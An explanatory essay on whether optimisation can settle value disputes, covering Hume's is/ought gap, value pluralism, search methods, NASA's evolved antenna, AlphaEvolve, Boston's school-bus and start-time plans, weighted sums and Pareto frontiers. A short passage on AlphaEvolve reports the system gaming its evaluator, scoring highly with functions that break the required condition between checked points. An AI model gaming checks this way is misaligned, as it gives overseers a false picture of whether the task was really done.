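# Can machine optimisation resolve disputes about values, and what is lost when values are simplified for it?

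## Optimisation, value questions and what it means to resolve one

Optimisation is the search through a set of options for the one that scores best on a stated measure. Engineers use it to design antennas, and transport planners to draw bus routes. Most of today's artificial intelligence depends on it, because developers train a neural network by adjusting its numerical settings until a measure of its errors stops falling. Some researchers have proposed that AI systems could also help with disputes about values, such as who should come first in the queue for a donated kidney, or whom a driverless car should protect in an unavoidable crash. Judging these proposals requires knowing what an optimiser needs before it can start, and what would count as resolving such a dispute.

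### The parts of an optimisation problem

Suppose a town has four possible designs for a bridge and wants the cheapest one that will carry a 60-tonne load. The designs are the candidates. The objective function is the rule that gives each candidate a score, in this case its cost, which the town wants to minimise. The 60-tonne requirement is a constraint, a condition that a design must meet whatever its score. The search procedure is the method for examining the candidates, and with only four, a clerk could do it by hand.

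| Design | Cost | Load it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Timber trestle | £1.1 million | 35 tonnes |
| Steel girder | £1.8 million | 70 tonnes |
| Concrete arch | £2.3 million | 90 tonnes |
| Cable-stayed | £4.0 million | 120 tonnes |

The timber trestle costs least but fails the constraint. Of the designs that pass, the steel girder is the cheapest, and that is the answer. A real design problem has millions of combinations of beam depth, steel grade and pier spacing, and nobody can price them all. Software might instead take a workable design, change one detail, keep the change if the new version is cheaper and still carries the load, and repeat. (An engineer who stops at the first design that meets a set standard is doing something else, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing.)

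*Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) defines optimisation in general terms as choosing, from a set of objects M, an x such that f(x) ≥ f(m) for every m in M, where f is the objective function. For the bridge, f is the cost with a minus sign in front. The definition requires f to rank every pair of candidates. M also contains models of things, not the things themselves, so the optimum is the best of the available drawings, and a mistake in the drawings carries through to the result.

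The formula doesn't specify how to choose f. The town chose cost, but if it had chosen strength, the same procedure would have picked the cable-stayed design, and that design would have had an equal claim to be optimal. For most bridges this causes no trouble, because the people who pay for them and drive over them agree well enough about what makes a good bridge.

### Contested value questions

Now suppose the bridge needs an approach road. A road through an old neighbourhood would cost £30 million and require demolishing 60 homes. A road around the neighbourhood would cost £48 million and spare them all.

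The town can also treat this as an optimisation problem by charging each plan a sum for every household it displaces, on top of the compensation already in the budget. The two plans then score equally when the charge is £300,000 per household (the £18 million difference divided by 60). A computer can calculate that figure at once, but the town disagrees about whether a forced move is worse than £300,000 less for its schools and clinics, and the figure doesn't help answer that. Some residents will add that no sum could make the demolition right, so they want a constraint that rules it out instead of a charge.

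This is a contested value question, meaning that people would still disagree about what matters, or how much, even if they agreed on all the relevant facts. "Facts" here means descriptive facts, such as costs, traffic and the number of homes. Some philosophers believe there are also facts about right and wrong, and people who agreed on those too would have nothing left to argue about.

Other kinds of disagreement can look like disputes about values. If two engineers expect different amounts of traffic on the new road, they have a factual dispute. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, gives a simpler example in which Alice thinks the cinema is open, Bob thinks it is closed, and either of them can go and check. The engineers can't yet check the traffic of 2045, so part of their problem is uncertainty, which they may share without disagreeing. A forecast with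 well-calibrated probabilities helps with that. A person can also be uncertain about values, such as whether the demolition would be wrong, without disagreeing with anyone.

Disputes can also arise from conflicting interests. The haulier whose lorries would save half an hour a day and the woman whose kitchen lies on the planned route may agree on every fact, and even on what would be fair, but want different things. Robinson calls this a preference disagreement. In her example, Carla wants a skiing holiday and Dan wants to go snorkelling, and neither thinks the other is mistaken. She contrasts them with Emma and Fred, who would both like to keep taking holidays, but only if it is morally permissible. Emma thinks they ought to give the money to charity, and Fred thinks they have no such duty. They disagree even though their interests coincide. In the town, the equivalent would be two people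 who live miles from the river and never drive, but still quarrel over whether a council may clear 60 households to save public money.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume observed in Book III of his *Treatise of Human Nature* that we seldom distinguish an enemy's opposition to our interests from real villainy. He added that the feelings they provoke are distinct, and that a person of good judgement can keep them apart.

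A public inquiry into the road would contain all of these, often within one speech. The definition also depends on people agreeing on all the facts, which they never do. Calling a question contested is therefore a judgement about what people would still disagree about if they did. That judgement can be wrong, since some disputes that sound like clashes of principle end when someone produces a decent traffic count.

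### From "is" to "ought"

Hume also gave the classic statement of why facts alone do not settle what to do. He observed that writers on morals begin by reasoning about what is the case, then shift without notice to what ought to be. Because "ought" expresses a new relation, he argued, a writer who uses it should explain how it can follow from other relations "which are entirely different from it". Later philosophers restated the point as the claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is.

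"The road through the neighbourhood would save £18 million and destroy 60 homes" is a description. Whether the council ought to build the road does not follow from it without a premise about how homes weigh against money. The argument needs that premise even if it is so widely shared that nobody states it. Carissimo and Korecki apply this to computer models of society. A model can represent how things are and how they might be under other settings, but reading the top-scoring setting as what ought to be is a fallacy, because the ranking rests on a measure that the user chose.

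Hume held that reason can affect conduct in only two ways. It can show us that something we would desire or fear exists, and it can trace the causes and effects that would get us what we want. Moral judgement, in his view, was a matter of feeling. An optimiser could perhaps do both of these things better than any person, but on Hume's account the moral judgement would still have to be made.

One can accept Hume's gap between facts and values without accepting his theory of feeling. Someone who believes in moral truths may hold that we learn them by reflecting on cases, and may then argue from those truths and the facts together. Hume's point excludes only deriving values from descriptive data alone, however much data there is.

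### One value or several, and whether there is a truth about them

How much we can expect from a search depends partly on two older disagreements in philosophy. One is between value monism, the view that there is only one ultimate value, and value pluralism, the view that there are several, which do not reduce to one another or to some higher value. Utilitarians are the usual example of monists. If happiness is the one ultimate value, friendship and knowledge are good only so far as they add to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* counts simplicity as an advantage of monism, but adds that monism may be too simple to capture the texture of ethical life. Monism predominated for most of the history of philosophy, but Blum finds only a few contemporary authors who defend it.

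A monist believes that the right objective function exists, at least in principle, and that the task is to measure it. A pluralist has to explain how the town should weigh public money against people's homes, and some pluralists think that certain options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Agreeing on a general theory would not settle the matter either. Robinson thinks that people who all accepted consequentialism for machines, the idea that a machine should judge choices by their expected consequences, would be unlikely to agree on which version of it was right.

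Technical work on AI tends to ignore all this. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described what values are, 82 per cent used people's preferences as a proxy for values, and 87 per cent relied on utility maximisation, which means scoring outcomes on a single scale and aiming for the highest score. They gathered the sample by following citations to four well-known papers on training models from human preferences, so the last two figures partly reflect how the sample was chosen. The reviewers also agreed only 54 per cent of the time on whether a paper was monist or pluralist, which may be because the questionnaire was weak or because such papers rarely take a position.

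The other disagreement concerns truth. Moral realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005). Anti-realists deny one or the other. The noncognitivists among them think that "the council ought to spare those homes" does not purport to report a fact, while the error theorists think that it does but that every such claim is false. Many accounts of realism also require moral facts to be independent of human minds, but that condition is hard to pin down. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of cars, which exist only because people designed them but do not vanish when everyone stops thinking about them.

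The two disagreements are independent, so a philosopher can believe both that there are several ultimate values and that claims about them are true or false.

### Three senses of "resolve"

Resolving the dispute about the road may mean finding the correct answer to whether it would be wrong to clear 60 homes for this saving. It may mean deriving one decision from the townspeople's differing judgements, as a referendum does. Or it may mean reaching a settlement that the opponents accept, perhaps the longer road with a toll to help pay for it, even though nobody on either side has changed their mind.

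Resolving a dispute in one sense does not guarantee resolving it in the others. A referendum won by 52 per cent produces a decision the same evening, but it does not show that the majority was right, and the residents may still block the bulldozers. A philosopher might find the correct answer and convince no one. A settlement might last 50 years and be unjust throughout, if the people it disadvantaged had no part in making it.

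Each sense also calls for its own evidence. Showing that an answer is correct requires evidence about moral truth. Alice and Bob know what would prove one of them right about the cinema, but Robinson points out that people who disagree morally often do not agree on what would count as proof. One proposal for getting around this difficulty is to make the machine morally uncertain. It treats people's opinions as evidence, assigns a probability to each rival view, and picks the option with the highest expected moral value.

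In the case of Emma and Fred, suppose the machine gives each of their views a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that ignoring a real duty to give would be a wrong of size 100, while giving without any duty would be a loss of size 5. Keeping the holiday then has an expected moral loss of 50, and donating has one of 2.5, so the machine recommends donating. The arithmetic is easy, but it doesn't supply the two probabilities or the two sizes. Robinson worries that with such methods the result may depend entirely on how the system gathers and uses moral evidence, and that we may be less sure about this than about the moral questions themselves.

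Deriving one decision from people's judgements requires an accurate record of those judgements and a defence of the rule that combines them, since different rules can give different results. It does not require evidence of moral truth. Robinson's example is a kidney exchange project in which Freedman and colleagues asked people which patient characteristics should count, combined the replies into weights, and used them to improve the matching algorithm.

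The evidence for a settlement is that the opponents agree to the terms and keep to them after the next election. Robinson notes that no method of compromise can guarantee acceptance by everyone. She also quotes the Moral Machine researchers, whose experiment was about how driverless cars should behave in crashes. They warned that even if ethicists all agreed on a solution, their work would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused the cars.

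People can also disagree about which sense to aim for. Robinson imagines a dispute over compulsory seatbelts, in which some people think the rule is morally required because it saves lives and others find it repugnant because it infringes on freedom. A designer might have the machine take a vote, but somebody will object that questions of liberty shouldn't be decided by vote. The designer then needs a method for handling that objection, and people can object to that method too. Eventually the designer has to start without full agreement or certainty. Robinson advises starting where the moral risk is lowest, considering both the chance of a moral mistake and how bad it would be. She concedes that this doesn't favour any one method in general. A designer also needs some view of what is bad before estimating how bad a mistake would be.

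### The dispute about search

Optimists about machine optimisation regard value questions as hard problems that better search will solve. Bogosian, whom Robinson quotes, proposes to assume that "there is a correct moral theory which we are searching for", and to give rival theories some weight in the meantime. An optimist can add that nobody has yet examined moral arguments as thoroughly as a machine might, and that long disagreement does not prove a question unanswerable. Sceptics hold that the search cannot begin until someone has answered the value question, because the objective function must contain the answer. Carissimo and Korecki argue that a more powerful optimiser does not help, because using a second optimiser to pick the objective only raises the question of what the second one should aim at, and leaving the choice to an AI is still a human choice. Rittel and Webber (1973) had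 already written in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* that, in social policy, talk of "optimal solutions" makes no sense "unless severe qualifications are imposed first". The optimist's best reply is that a machine could look for the right objective function, as a physicist looks for a theory, without being given one at the start. The sceptic will then ask how the machine, or anyone checking its work, could tell that it had found the right one.

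## Why search succeeds on engineering problems

An engineer can usually tell when a search has found a good design, because the design passes its tests. Search may succeed in engineering because the problems have many good solutions. Thousands of different bridges would carry the load, and the software needs to find only one. If that is the main reason, machines should fail on questions with a single right answer, whatever the subject. Alternatively, search may succeed because everyone involved accepts a test that a computer can apply quickly, in which case the number of good answers matters much less.

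### Good enough answers and blind search

In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people and firms rarely look for the best option, because they have neither the time nor the information to compare them all. Instead they satisfice, which means they take the first option that meets their standard. They raise that standard if good options turn up easily and lower it if the search drags on. Simon and James March illustrated the idea in *Organizations* (1958) with a search for a needle in a haystack. Someone who wants the sharpest needle has to find and compare every one, while someone who wants to sew can stop at the first that is sharp enough.

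Arithmetic shows how much easier the second task is. Suppose that a share p of all candidates is acceptable and that the search picks candidates at random, without using the results of earlier tries. Each try fails with probability 1 − p, so n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of finding at least one acceptable candidate is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one candidate in a thousand is acceptable, 3,000 tries have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

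The formula does not include the total number of candidates. If one design in a thousand is good enough, the search takes about 3,000 tries whether there are a million possible designs or a trillion trillion. This is the best argument that engineering is easy because enough of the possible designs are acceptable.

Blind search is very slow when good answers are rare. By the same formula, a 95 per cent chance of success takes about 3/p tries when p is small. If only one candidate in 10²⁰ is acceptable, a computer that tests a billion candidates a second would need about 9,500 years to reach that chance.

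### What a score adds

A lock with 20 dials of ten digits each has 10²⁰ combinations, and only one opens it. A thief who guesses at random would need those 9,500 years even with the fast computer. But if the lock displays how many dials are correct, the thief can turn the first dial until the number goes up, leave it there, and move on to the second. That takes at most nine turns per dial, or 180 in all. There is still only one correct combination, but the thief now gets a score after every turn instead of just a pass or fail.

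Much of the search engineers use works like this. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain it with a puzzle about 50 points. The aim is to join as many pairs of points as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. The score is the number of lines, minus a penalty for forbidden loops. A program can start with a random network and improve it one line at a time, much as the software did with the details of the bridge. This method is usually called hill-climbing, and it stops when no single change improves the score.

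Unlike with the lock, the program can get stuck on a mediocre network that no small change will improve, because a line that improves the score now may block a much better arrangement later. Software can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by restarting from different networks or working on many candidates at once.

A score also has to reflect partial progress. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues tried to arrange cylinders so that each touched all the others. The obvious score is the number that touch, but it is the same for a near miss as for a wide gap. A score based on the distances worked faster and gave better results.

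### An antenna for three small satellites

An early success was an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three satellites, each about half a metre across, to study how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Linden, Hornby and colleagues designed the antenna with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that keeps a population of candidate designs, varies the better ones and discards the worse.

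The mission's requirements were numerical. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and 15 wide. At angles between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. Its voltage standing wave ratio, which measures how much power bounces back instead of going out and is 1 for a perfect antenna, had to stay below 1.2 when transmitting and 1.5 when receiving.

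Each candidate was a short set of building instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle". A simulator calculated the antenna's performance, and the program multiplied three numbers to get a score, with lower scores being better: one for reflected power, one for shortfalls in signal strength, and one for the count of angles at which the signal fell below the minimum. Reducing reflected power improved the score a lot until a design met the limits, less just beyond them, and not at all once the ratio used to measure it fell below 1.1. Linden and colleagues had in effect built satisficing, which means accepting a result that is good enough, into this part of the score.

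While the first antenna was going through its flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, so the antenna also had to work at angles close to its axis. The four-armed design could not, because its symmetry left a dead spot along the axis. The engineers told the program to try single-armed antennas instead, ruled out branching wires because they had proved hard to make accurately, and rewrote parts of the score. They had a new prototype within a month. Tests at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed that it met the requirements, and the satellites launched on 22 March 2006.

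A contractor had also designed an antenna for the mission by conventional methods. In the team's own tests on a mock-up, efficiency was 38 per cent with two of the contractor's antennas, 80 per cent with one contractor antenna and one evolved antenna, and 93 per cent with two evolved antennas. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, and the conventional one took about five.

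It is unclear whether this success depends on there being many good antennas. A NASA summary, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, reports that the team used two algorithms, which described and scored antennas differently. The team built the best design from each, so at least two designs were worth building. That doesn't show how common such designs are, because two guided searches can both find rare ones. The change of orbit is more informative. It ruled out every four-armed antenna, and the search recovered within weeks because the engineers could turn the new requirement into a new score.

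### AlphaEvolve

In the antenna program, the variations were largely random. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, large language models propose them. These models are trained on vast amounts of text and code, so their suggestions tend to be sensible. Each candidate is a computer program. An evaluator runs and scores it, and the better programs become the starting point for the next round. The user normally supplies the evaluator.

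Calling a language model takes much more time and computation than adding one line to a network. So for most of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues asked the model to write programs that search for a solution, rather than to produce the solution itself. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best result so far, and one call to the model could start millions of quick trials.

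Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity worldwide. The system also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent.

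A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported results from outside the company's own data centres. On a standard problem in running electricity grids, the system raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14 per cent to over 88 per cent. The firm FM Logistic used it to improve an already heavily optimised routing solution by 10.4 per cent, saving more than 15,000 kilometres of driving a year. The developer reported these successes itself. Georgiev and colleagues, one of whom helped build the system, also list failures among their 67 problems, including some on which AlphaEvolve did not match results already in the literature.

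They also point out that even if a problem has only one best solution, many different programs may generate it. The best network for the 50-point puzzle, for instance, has a short description in code, while most mediocre networks probably don't. The share of good answers, p, therefore depends partly on how the engineer describes the candidates, and an answer that is rare under one description can be common under a better one.

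AlphaEvolve can also earn a high score without solving the problem. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but an evaluator can check only finitely many points, so a function that dips below zero between them can pass. Georgiev and colleagues call this cheating. They could recognise it because they knew what they had meant the evaluator to test, and could then write a stricter one.

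Getting the evaluator right may take much longer than running the search. Georgiev and colleagues usually prepared a problem in a few hours at most. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, reports that the experts spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead to valid solutions. They discovered many of the details only after seeing early results. An agreed goal does not guarantee a correct score, but it gives people a way to notice when the score is wrong.

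### Targets with very few good answers

Search can succeed even when solutions are rare. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give the example of flight in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about how likely humanity is to reach a very good future. Hardly any of the ways to shape metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are everywhere because designers aimed at flight. Natural selection also produced flight more than once, though hardly any possible genomes produce working wings.

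Aircraft design and natural selection both had feedback. A designer can compare a glide of 50 metres with one of 80, and an animal that falls a little more slowly may survive a little more often. Natural selection produced flight without any agreement about what flight is for. A process needs some stable measure of success to find a narrow target. Agreement becomes necessary when people have to choose that measure or live with the results.

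Mathematical proof is a harder test, because a single false step invalidates a proof. A theorem may have many valid proofs, but they are a tiny fraction of all possible strings of symbols. Proof assistants such as Lean can check proofs mechanically, accepting one only if every step follows from definitions and results already in the system.

Georgiev and colleagues took one result, about Kakeya sets, from search to a machine-checked proof. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small such a set can be. The team worked in a finite space whose coordinates run from 0 to p − 1, where p is now a prime number. In three dimensions, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points in the space. This slightly refined the previous best result.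 Another Google system, Deep Think, then derived the formula and a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, put the proof in a form Lean could check.

The same method did not work in four dimensions, where the proof involved elliptic curves, a more advanced subject, and was too difficult for AlphaProof. The mathematicians checked that proof by hand. Even in three dimensions, somebody had to confirm that the formal statement in Lean expressed the intended theorem, because Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the statement it receives.

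These cases count against abundance as the main explanation. They also show that a checkable test can both recognise a correct answer and guide a search towards one. Lean is extremely good at recognising correct proofs but gives much less guidance, since a proof that fails at the last step may be one idea away from success or hopeless. In the Kakeya case, most of the guidance came from the size of each set, which AlphaEvolve could score long before anyone had a proof. Georgiev and colleagues found that the system does best with smooth scores that it can improve step by step, and they think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

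Search takes less effort when good answers are common, and a graded score can compensate when they are rare. Neither common answers nor a graded score helps if nobody can recognise a good answer. Moral questions have this problem, because people who disagree about them have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean that they all accept.

### Recht's conditions and the problem of compilers

In *The Irrational Decision* (2026), Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, tries to set general conditions for when optimisation is appropriate. Jeremy Kun, a programmer, summarises them in a review of the book. The objective must be unambiguous, measurable and stable over time, and it must be possible to express the problem as an optimisation. Those with a stake in the outcome must also agree that a mathematical solution is good enough for practical purposes, even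 if it leaves some things out. Where these conditions are not met, Recht wants moral values and human expertise to guide the decision, and people to keep the power to change the rules.

The condition about stakeholders is met if they agree that the measure is good enough, even if they disagree about some of what matters in an antenna or a bridge. This is satisficing again, applied to the objective instead of the design. "Stable" also need not mean permanent. NASA changed its requirements halfway through the antenna project, but it specified the new ones exactly.

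Reviewers with mathematical backgrounds have largely accepted the limits Recht describes. Bultheel (2026), reviewing *The Irrational Decision* for the Mathematical Association of America, reduces them to cases where people cannot settle on a single goal or cannot quantify it. In a post on the book, the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho admits that researchers often invent an incorrect proxy and declare it the perfect objective. He adds that the best decision on average may not be the best for any particular person, although people readily assume it is.

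Kun agrees with much of this but thinks computers have little to do with it. Recht's examples of failure come largely from medical trials, behavioural economics and public policy, and Kun says people could have made the same mistakes with pencil and paper. He makes a similar point about one of Recht's examples of success, the scheme that matches American medical graduates to hospitals. It ran for nearly 50 years before it used a computer, and its organisers carried out the procedure by telephone in a single seven-hour day. If Kun is right, the limits Recht describes apply to formal rules in general, and faster machines will not remove them.

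Kun's other objection concerns compilers, which he works on. These programs translate the code people write into instructions for a processor. A compiler's output has clear measures of success: correctness, speed, memory use and power use. Engineers could state all this as one large optimisation problem, but instead they divide the work into a series of passes, each of which improves part of the program, mostly by rules of thumb. Programmers won't wait long for their code to compile, so there is little time to search for a better solution.

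Google DeepMind's results fit this account. AlphaEvolve sped up one widely used piece of AI code by up to 32.5 per cent, although compilers had already optimised it heavily. In 2026 the company reported that the system had also suggested new compiler strategies, which cut the storage that software takes up by nearly 9 per cent. Evidently, large improvements were still possible even though users had been satisfied with what compilers produced.

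Kun directs this objection at the suggestion that enough computing power will succeed once Recht's conditions hold. The objection doesn't address whether the conditions are necessary. Compilers meet them and still don't reach the optimum, because the search takes more time than the improvement is worth to the people waiting for it. They work well anyway because their users agree on what counts as a good result and will accept less than the best.

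### Wicked problems

Rittel and Webber, two Berkeley professors who wrote about planning, had drawn a similar boundary in 1973. They called the problems of science and engineering "tame". In a tame problem, such as forcing checkmate in five moves, the task is clear and everyone can see whether it has been done. They called problems of social policy, such as where to build a motorway or how to reduce crime, "wicked", by which they meant tricky, not evil.

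A wicked problem has no definitive description, because how people describe it depends on what they think should be done. If one person blames crime on too few police and another blames it on too few jobs, they are trying to solve different problems. Rittel and Webber argued that in a society with many values, any idea of the public good can be disputed and there is no objective definition of fairness. People can judge a policy better or worse, but it can't be correct or false the way a proof can.

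They also observed that a planner cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then easily undo it. But search depends on trying many candidates and discarding most of them. The antenna team could discard designs freely because the simulator was accurate about radio waves, which were what mattered. A city can simulate traffic too, but the simulation gives feedback only on the effects its builders included. If residents turn out to care about something else, the planner learns this after the land has been cleared.

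Even if all of this is right, Rittel and Webber may have drawn the line too sharply, because a social problem can contain tame parts. Once a city has decided which pupils are entitled to a bus, how far they may have to walk to the stop and when school begins, finding the cheapest set of routes is much like FM Logistic's problem. Boston tried optimisation on both the routes and the school start times.

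### Boston's school buses

In the winter of 2016 Boston Public Schools launched a competition for a better way to plan its bus routes. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sebastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won it. Their algorithm, described in *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, first assigns pupils to stops, then joins the stops into routes, and finally assigns buses to the routes. The district adopted the algorithm and cut its bus fleet by 7 per cent in the summer of 2017.

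According to the education news site The 74, the algorithm did in 30 minutes what had taken a team of ten staff 3,000 hours. After two years the district was running about 2,800 bus trips, nearly 400 fewer than before.

The competition had also asked for help with start times. These affect bus routes, because a bus can serve two or three schools in one morning if they open at different times. They also affect teenagers' sleep, parents' working hours and when small children come home. The MIT team used similar methods to search for timetables that would reduce costs while letting older pupils start later.

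In December 2017 the district announced new times for most of its schools, with many teenagers starting later and many younger children earlier. Parents protested, and the district withdrew the timetable before the end of the month. K-12 Dive, a news site for school administrators, later reported that the district had kept using the routing algorithm and that the MIT team had kept working with it on transport. Opponents of similar changes elsewhere have cited the effects on after-school activities, transport and mealtimes.

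The contrast fits Recht's conditions well. For the routes, the district could set a standard of service and then minimise the cost, and few people had reason to object to a cheaper route that met the standard. For start times, a computer could work out how much money a timetable would save and how many teenagers it would let sleep longer, but people had not agreed how much an hour of a teenager's sleep should count against an hour of a parent's work.

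Defenders of the plan replied that the old timetable was itself unfair. Nobody had designed it as a whole, and white pupils, they said, had more than their share of the popular start times. If so, the protest protected an arrangement that was hard to justify, and the families who had gained from it had the most to lose from equal treatment. The optimisation would also have been useful even though the district abandoned its result, because it showed that other timetables were possible and who would gain from them. The reply still depends on a view of what a fair distribution is. A parent who worked night shifts might have accepted the principle of equal treatment but objected that the new timetable ignored her hours.

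A different reply is that the optimisation worked but the plan failed politically. In K-12 Dive's report, Bertsimas attributed the opposition to personal loss: "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." The details of the case give this some support. Delarue told The 74 that the district has to redraw its bus routes almost from scratch every year because pupils change schools, so families are used to a new bus stop each September. School hours had changed far less, and people had arranged jobs and childcare around them. Parents might therefore have fought any large change at short notice, even one a committee had drawn up by hand.

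Bertsimas is not a neutral judge. INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* reports that a company he started, Dynamic Ideas, went on to develop school transport software and was in talks with almost 30 districts in 17 states about routes, start times or both. INFORMS, a professional association for operations research, was itself promoting the Boston project as a finalist for one of its prizes. Still, the interest from other districts suggests that officials did not regard the method as discredited.

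Boston alone can't show which explanation is right, because the routes and the start times differed in several ways. The new start times involved more disputed values, but they also imposed larger losses and upset older habits. A district could learn more by phasing in a new timetable over several years and paying for childcare for the families it inconvenienced. If the protests then faded, the trouble in Boston was probably the speed of the change and the losses it imposed. Even so, somebody would have had to decide how much protection families deserve after building their lives around the old hours, and parents could disagree about that even if they had all the figures.

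## Turning several values into one number

Analysts have two standard methods for comparing options like Boston's school timetables, which may be good for teenagers' sleep but bad for parents' working hours. They can combine each option's scores on the different values into a single number (scalarisation), or they can discard the clearly inferior options and let people choose among the rest.

### The weighted sum

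Most scalarisation uses a weighted sum. The analyst scores every option on each value, using a common scale such as 0 to 10 so that minutes of sleep and hours of childcare can go into one total. Each value then gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The computer multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results for each option and picks the one with the highest total.

Here are three invented timetables, scored for teenagers' sleep and for how well they suit working parents.

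| Timetable | Sleep | Parents' hours | Total if sleep has weight 0.7 | Total if sleep has weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late start | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Mixed start | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Early start | 4 | 7 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

The late start wins if sleep has a weight of 0.7, and the mixed start wins if it has a weight of 0.4, although the timetables and their effects are the same. The two tie at 5/9, or about 0.56, so people who weight sleep at 0.5 would get the opposite answer to people who weight it at 0.6.

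The meaning of a weight also depends on the scale used for the scores. Suppose a sleep score of 10 stands for an extra hour a night, and the analyst redefines it as two hours. Every sleep score halves. With the weight of sleep still at 0.7, the late start now gets 4.05 and the mixed start 4.15, so the choice reverses even though nobody has changed their mind. It is therefore better to ask people how much inconvenience to parents they would accept for an extra half-hour of sleep than to ask how important sleep is in general.

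### The Pareto frontier

The other method needs no weights. The analyst compares the options in pairs and removes any option if another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. This removes the early start, because the mixed start is better for both sleep and parents. Neither of the two remaining timetables beats the other on both values. They form the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved on one value without losing on another.

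People who care only about these two values can agree to drop the early start, however they weigh sleep against parents' hours. With thousands of options, this can remove most of the work. But the frontier usually contains more than one option, and *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (Kloumann and Tygert, 2020) points out that choosing among them is the question of fairness itself. A system that has to act must still pick one. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that it can only use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time.

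The frontier also doesn't reflect how much an option gains or loses. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the extreme example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both options are on the frontier because each is better than the other on one value. As analysts add more values, more options stay on the frontier, because it becomes harder for one option to match or beat another on all of them.

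### An option that no weights select

Suppose options A, B and C score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two values. All three are on the frontier, because C beats A on the second value and B on the first. If the weights on the two values are w and 1 − w, A's total is 10w, B's is 10(1 − w) and C's is always 4. Either A or B gets at least 5 whatever w is, so no choice of weights gives C the highest total.

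A compromise that scored (6, 6) would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. On a graph, (6, 6) lies beyond the straight line from A to B, while C, at (4, 4), lies between that line and the origin, in a dent in the frontier. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues note in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that options in such a dent cannot win under any linear weighting. An analyst who tries every possible weighting and reports the winners will therefore miss C, and people who see only the report won't know that a compromise existed.

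A rule that maximises the lower of the two scores does pick C, because A and B each have a score of 0. *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* (Akshat, Gentry and Raghavan, 2022) uses a rule of this kind to draw donation regions, so that the transplant centre with the fewest livers for its patients has as many as possible. This rule can also be extreme, since it ranks (4, 4) above (100, 3.9).

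Judging each option by its lower score still gives it a single number. Adding the square roots of the scores does too, and gives A and B about 3.2 each and C 4. So the example counts against adding up weighted scores, but other rules that produce a single number can choose C.

Whether C ought to win is less clear. A coin toss between A and B gives an average of 5 on each value, which is more than C offers. If the choice comes up every week, people can alternate between A and B and do better on both values than by always choosing C. But if it comes up only once, and the two scores measure the welfare of two people, the coin toss leaves one of them with nothing.

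### Livers and lungs

Dimitris Bertsimas, who helped design Boston's bus routes, has also worked on how to distribute donated livers in the United States. A liver can go to a patient near the donor's hospital or to a sicker patient further away. Sharing livers over longer distances gives the sickest patients a more equal chance wherever they live, but it raises costs and leaves the organ without a blood supply for longer.

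Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, simulated different distribution policies using records of patients and organs from 2010 and 2011. They ran each policy 20 times and averaged the results. Some policies divided the country into districts, and others drew circles around the donor's hospital. Under another, nearby patients in the most urgent category came first, and everyone else in the country got a score equal to their medical urgency minus λ times their distance from the donor's hospital.

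The number λ is the weight given to distance. Suppose one patient has an urgency of 35 and is 400 miles away, while another has an urgency of 30 and is 50 miles away. If λ is 0.02, they score 27 and 29, so the nearer patient gets the liver. If λ is 0.01, they score 31 and 29.5, so the sicker patient gets it. If λ is zero, distance is ignored.

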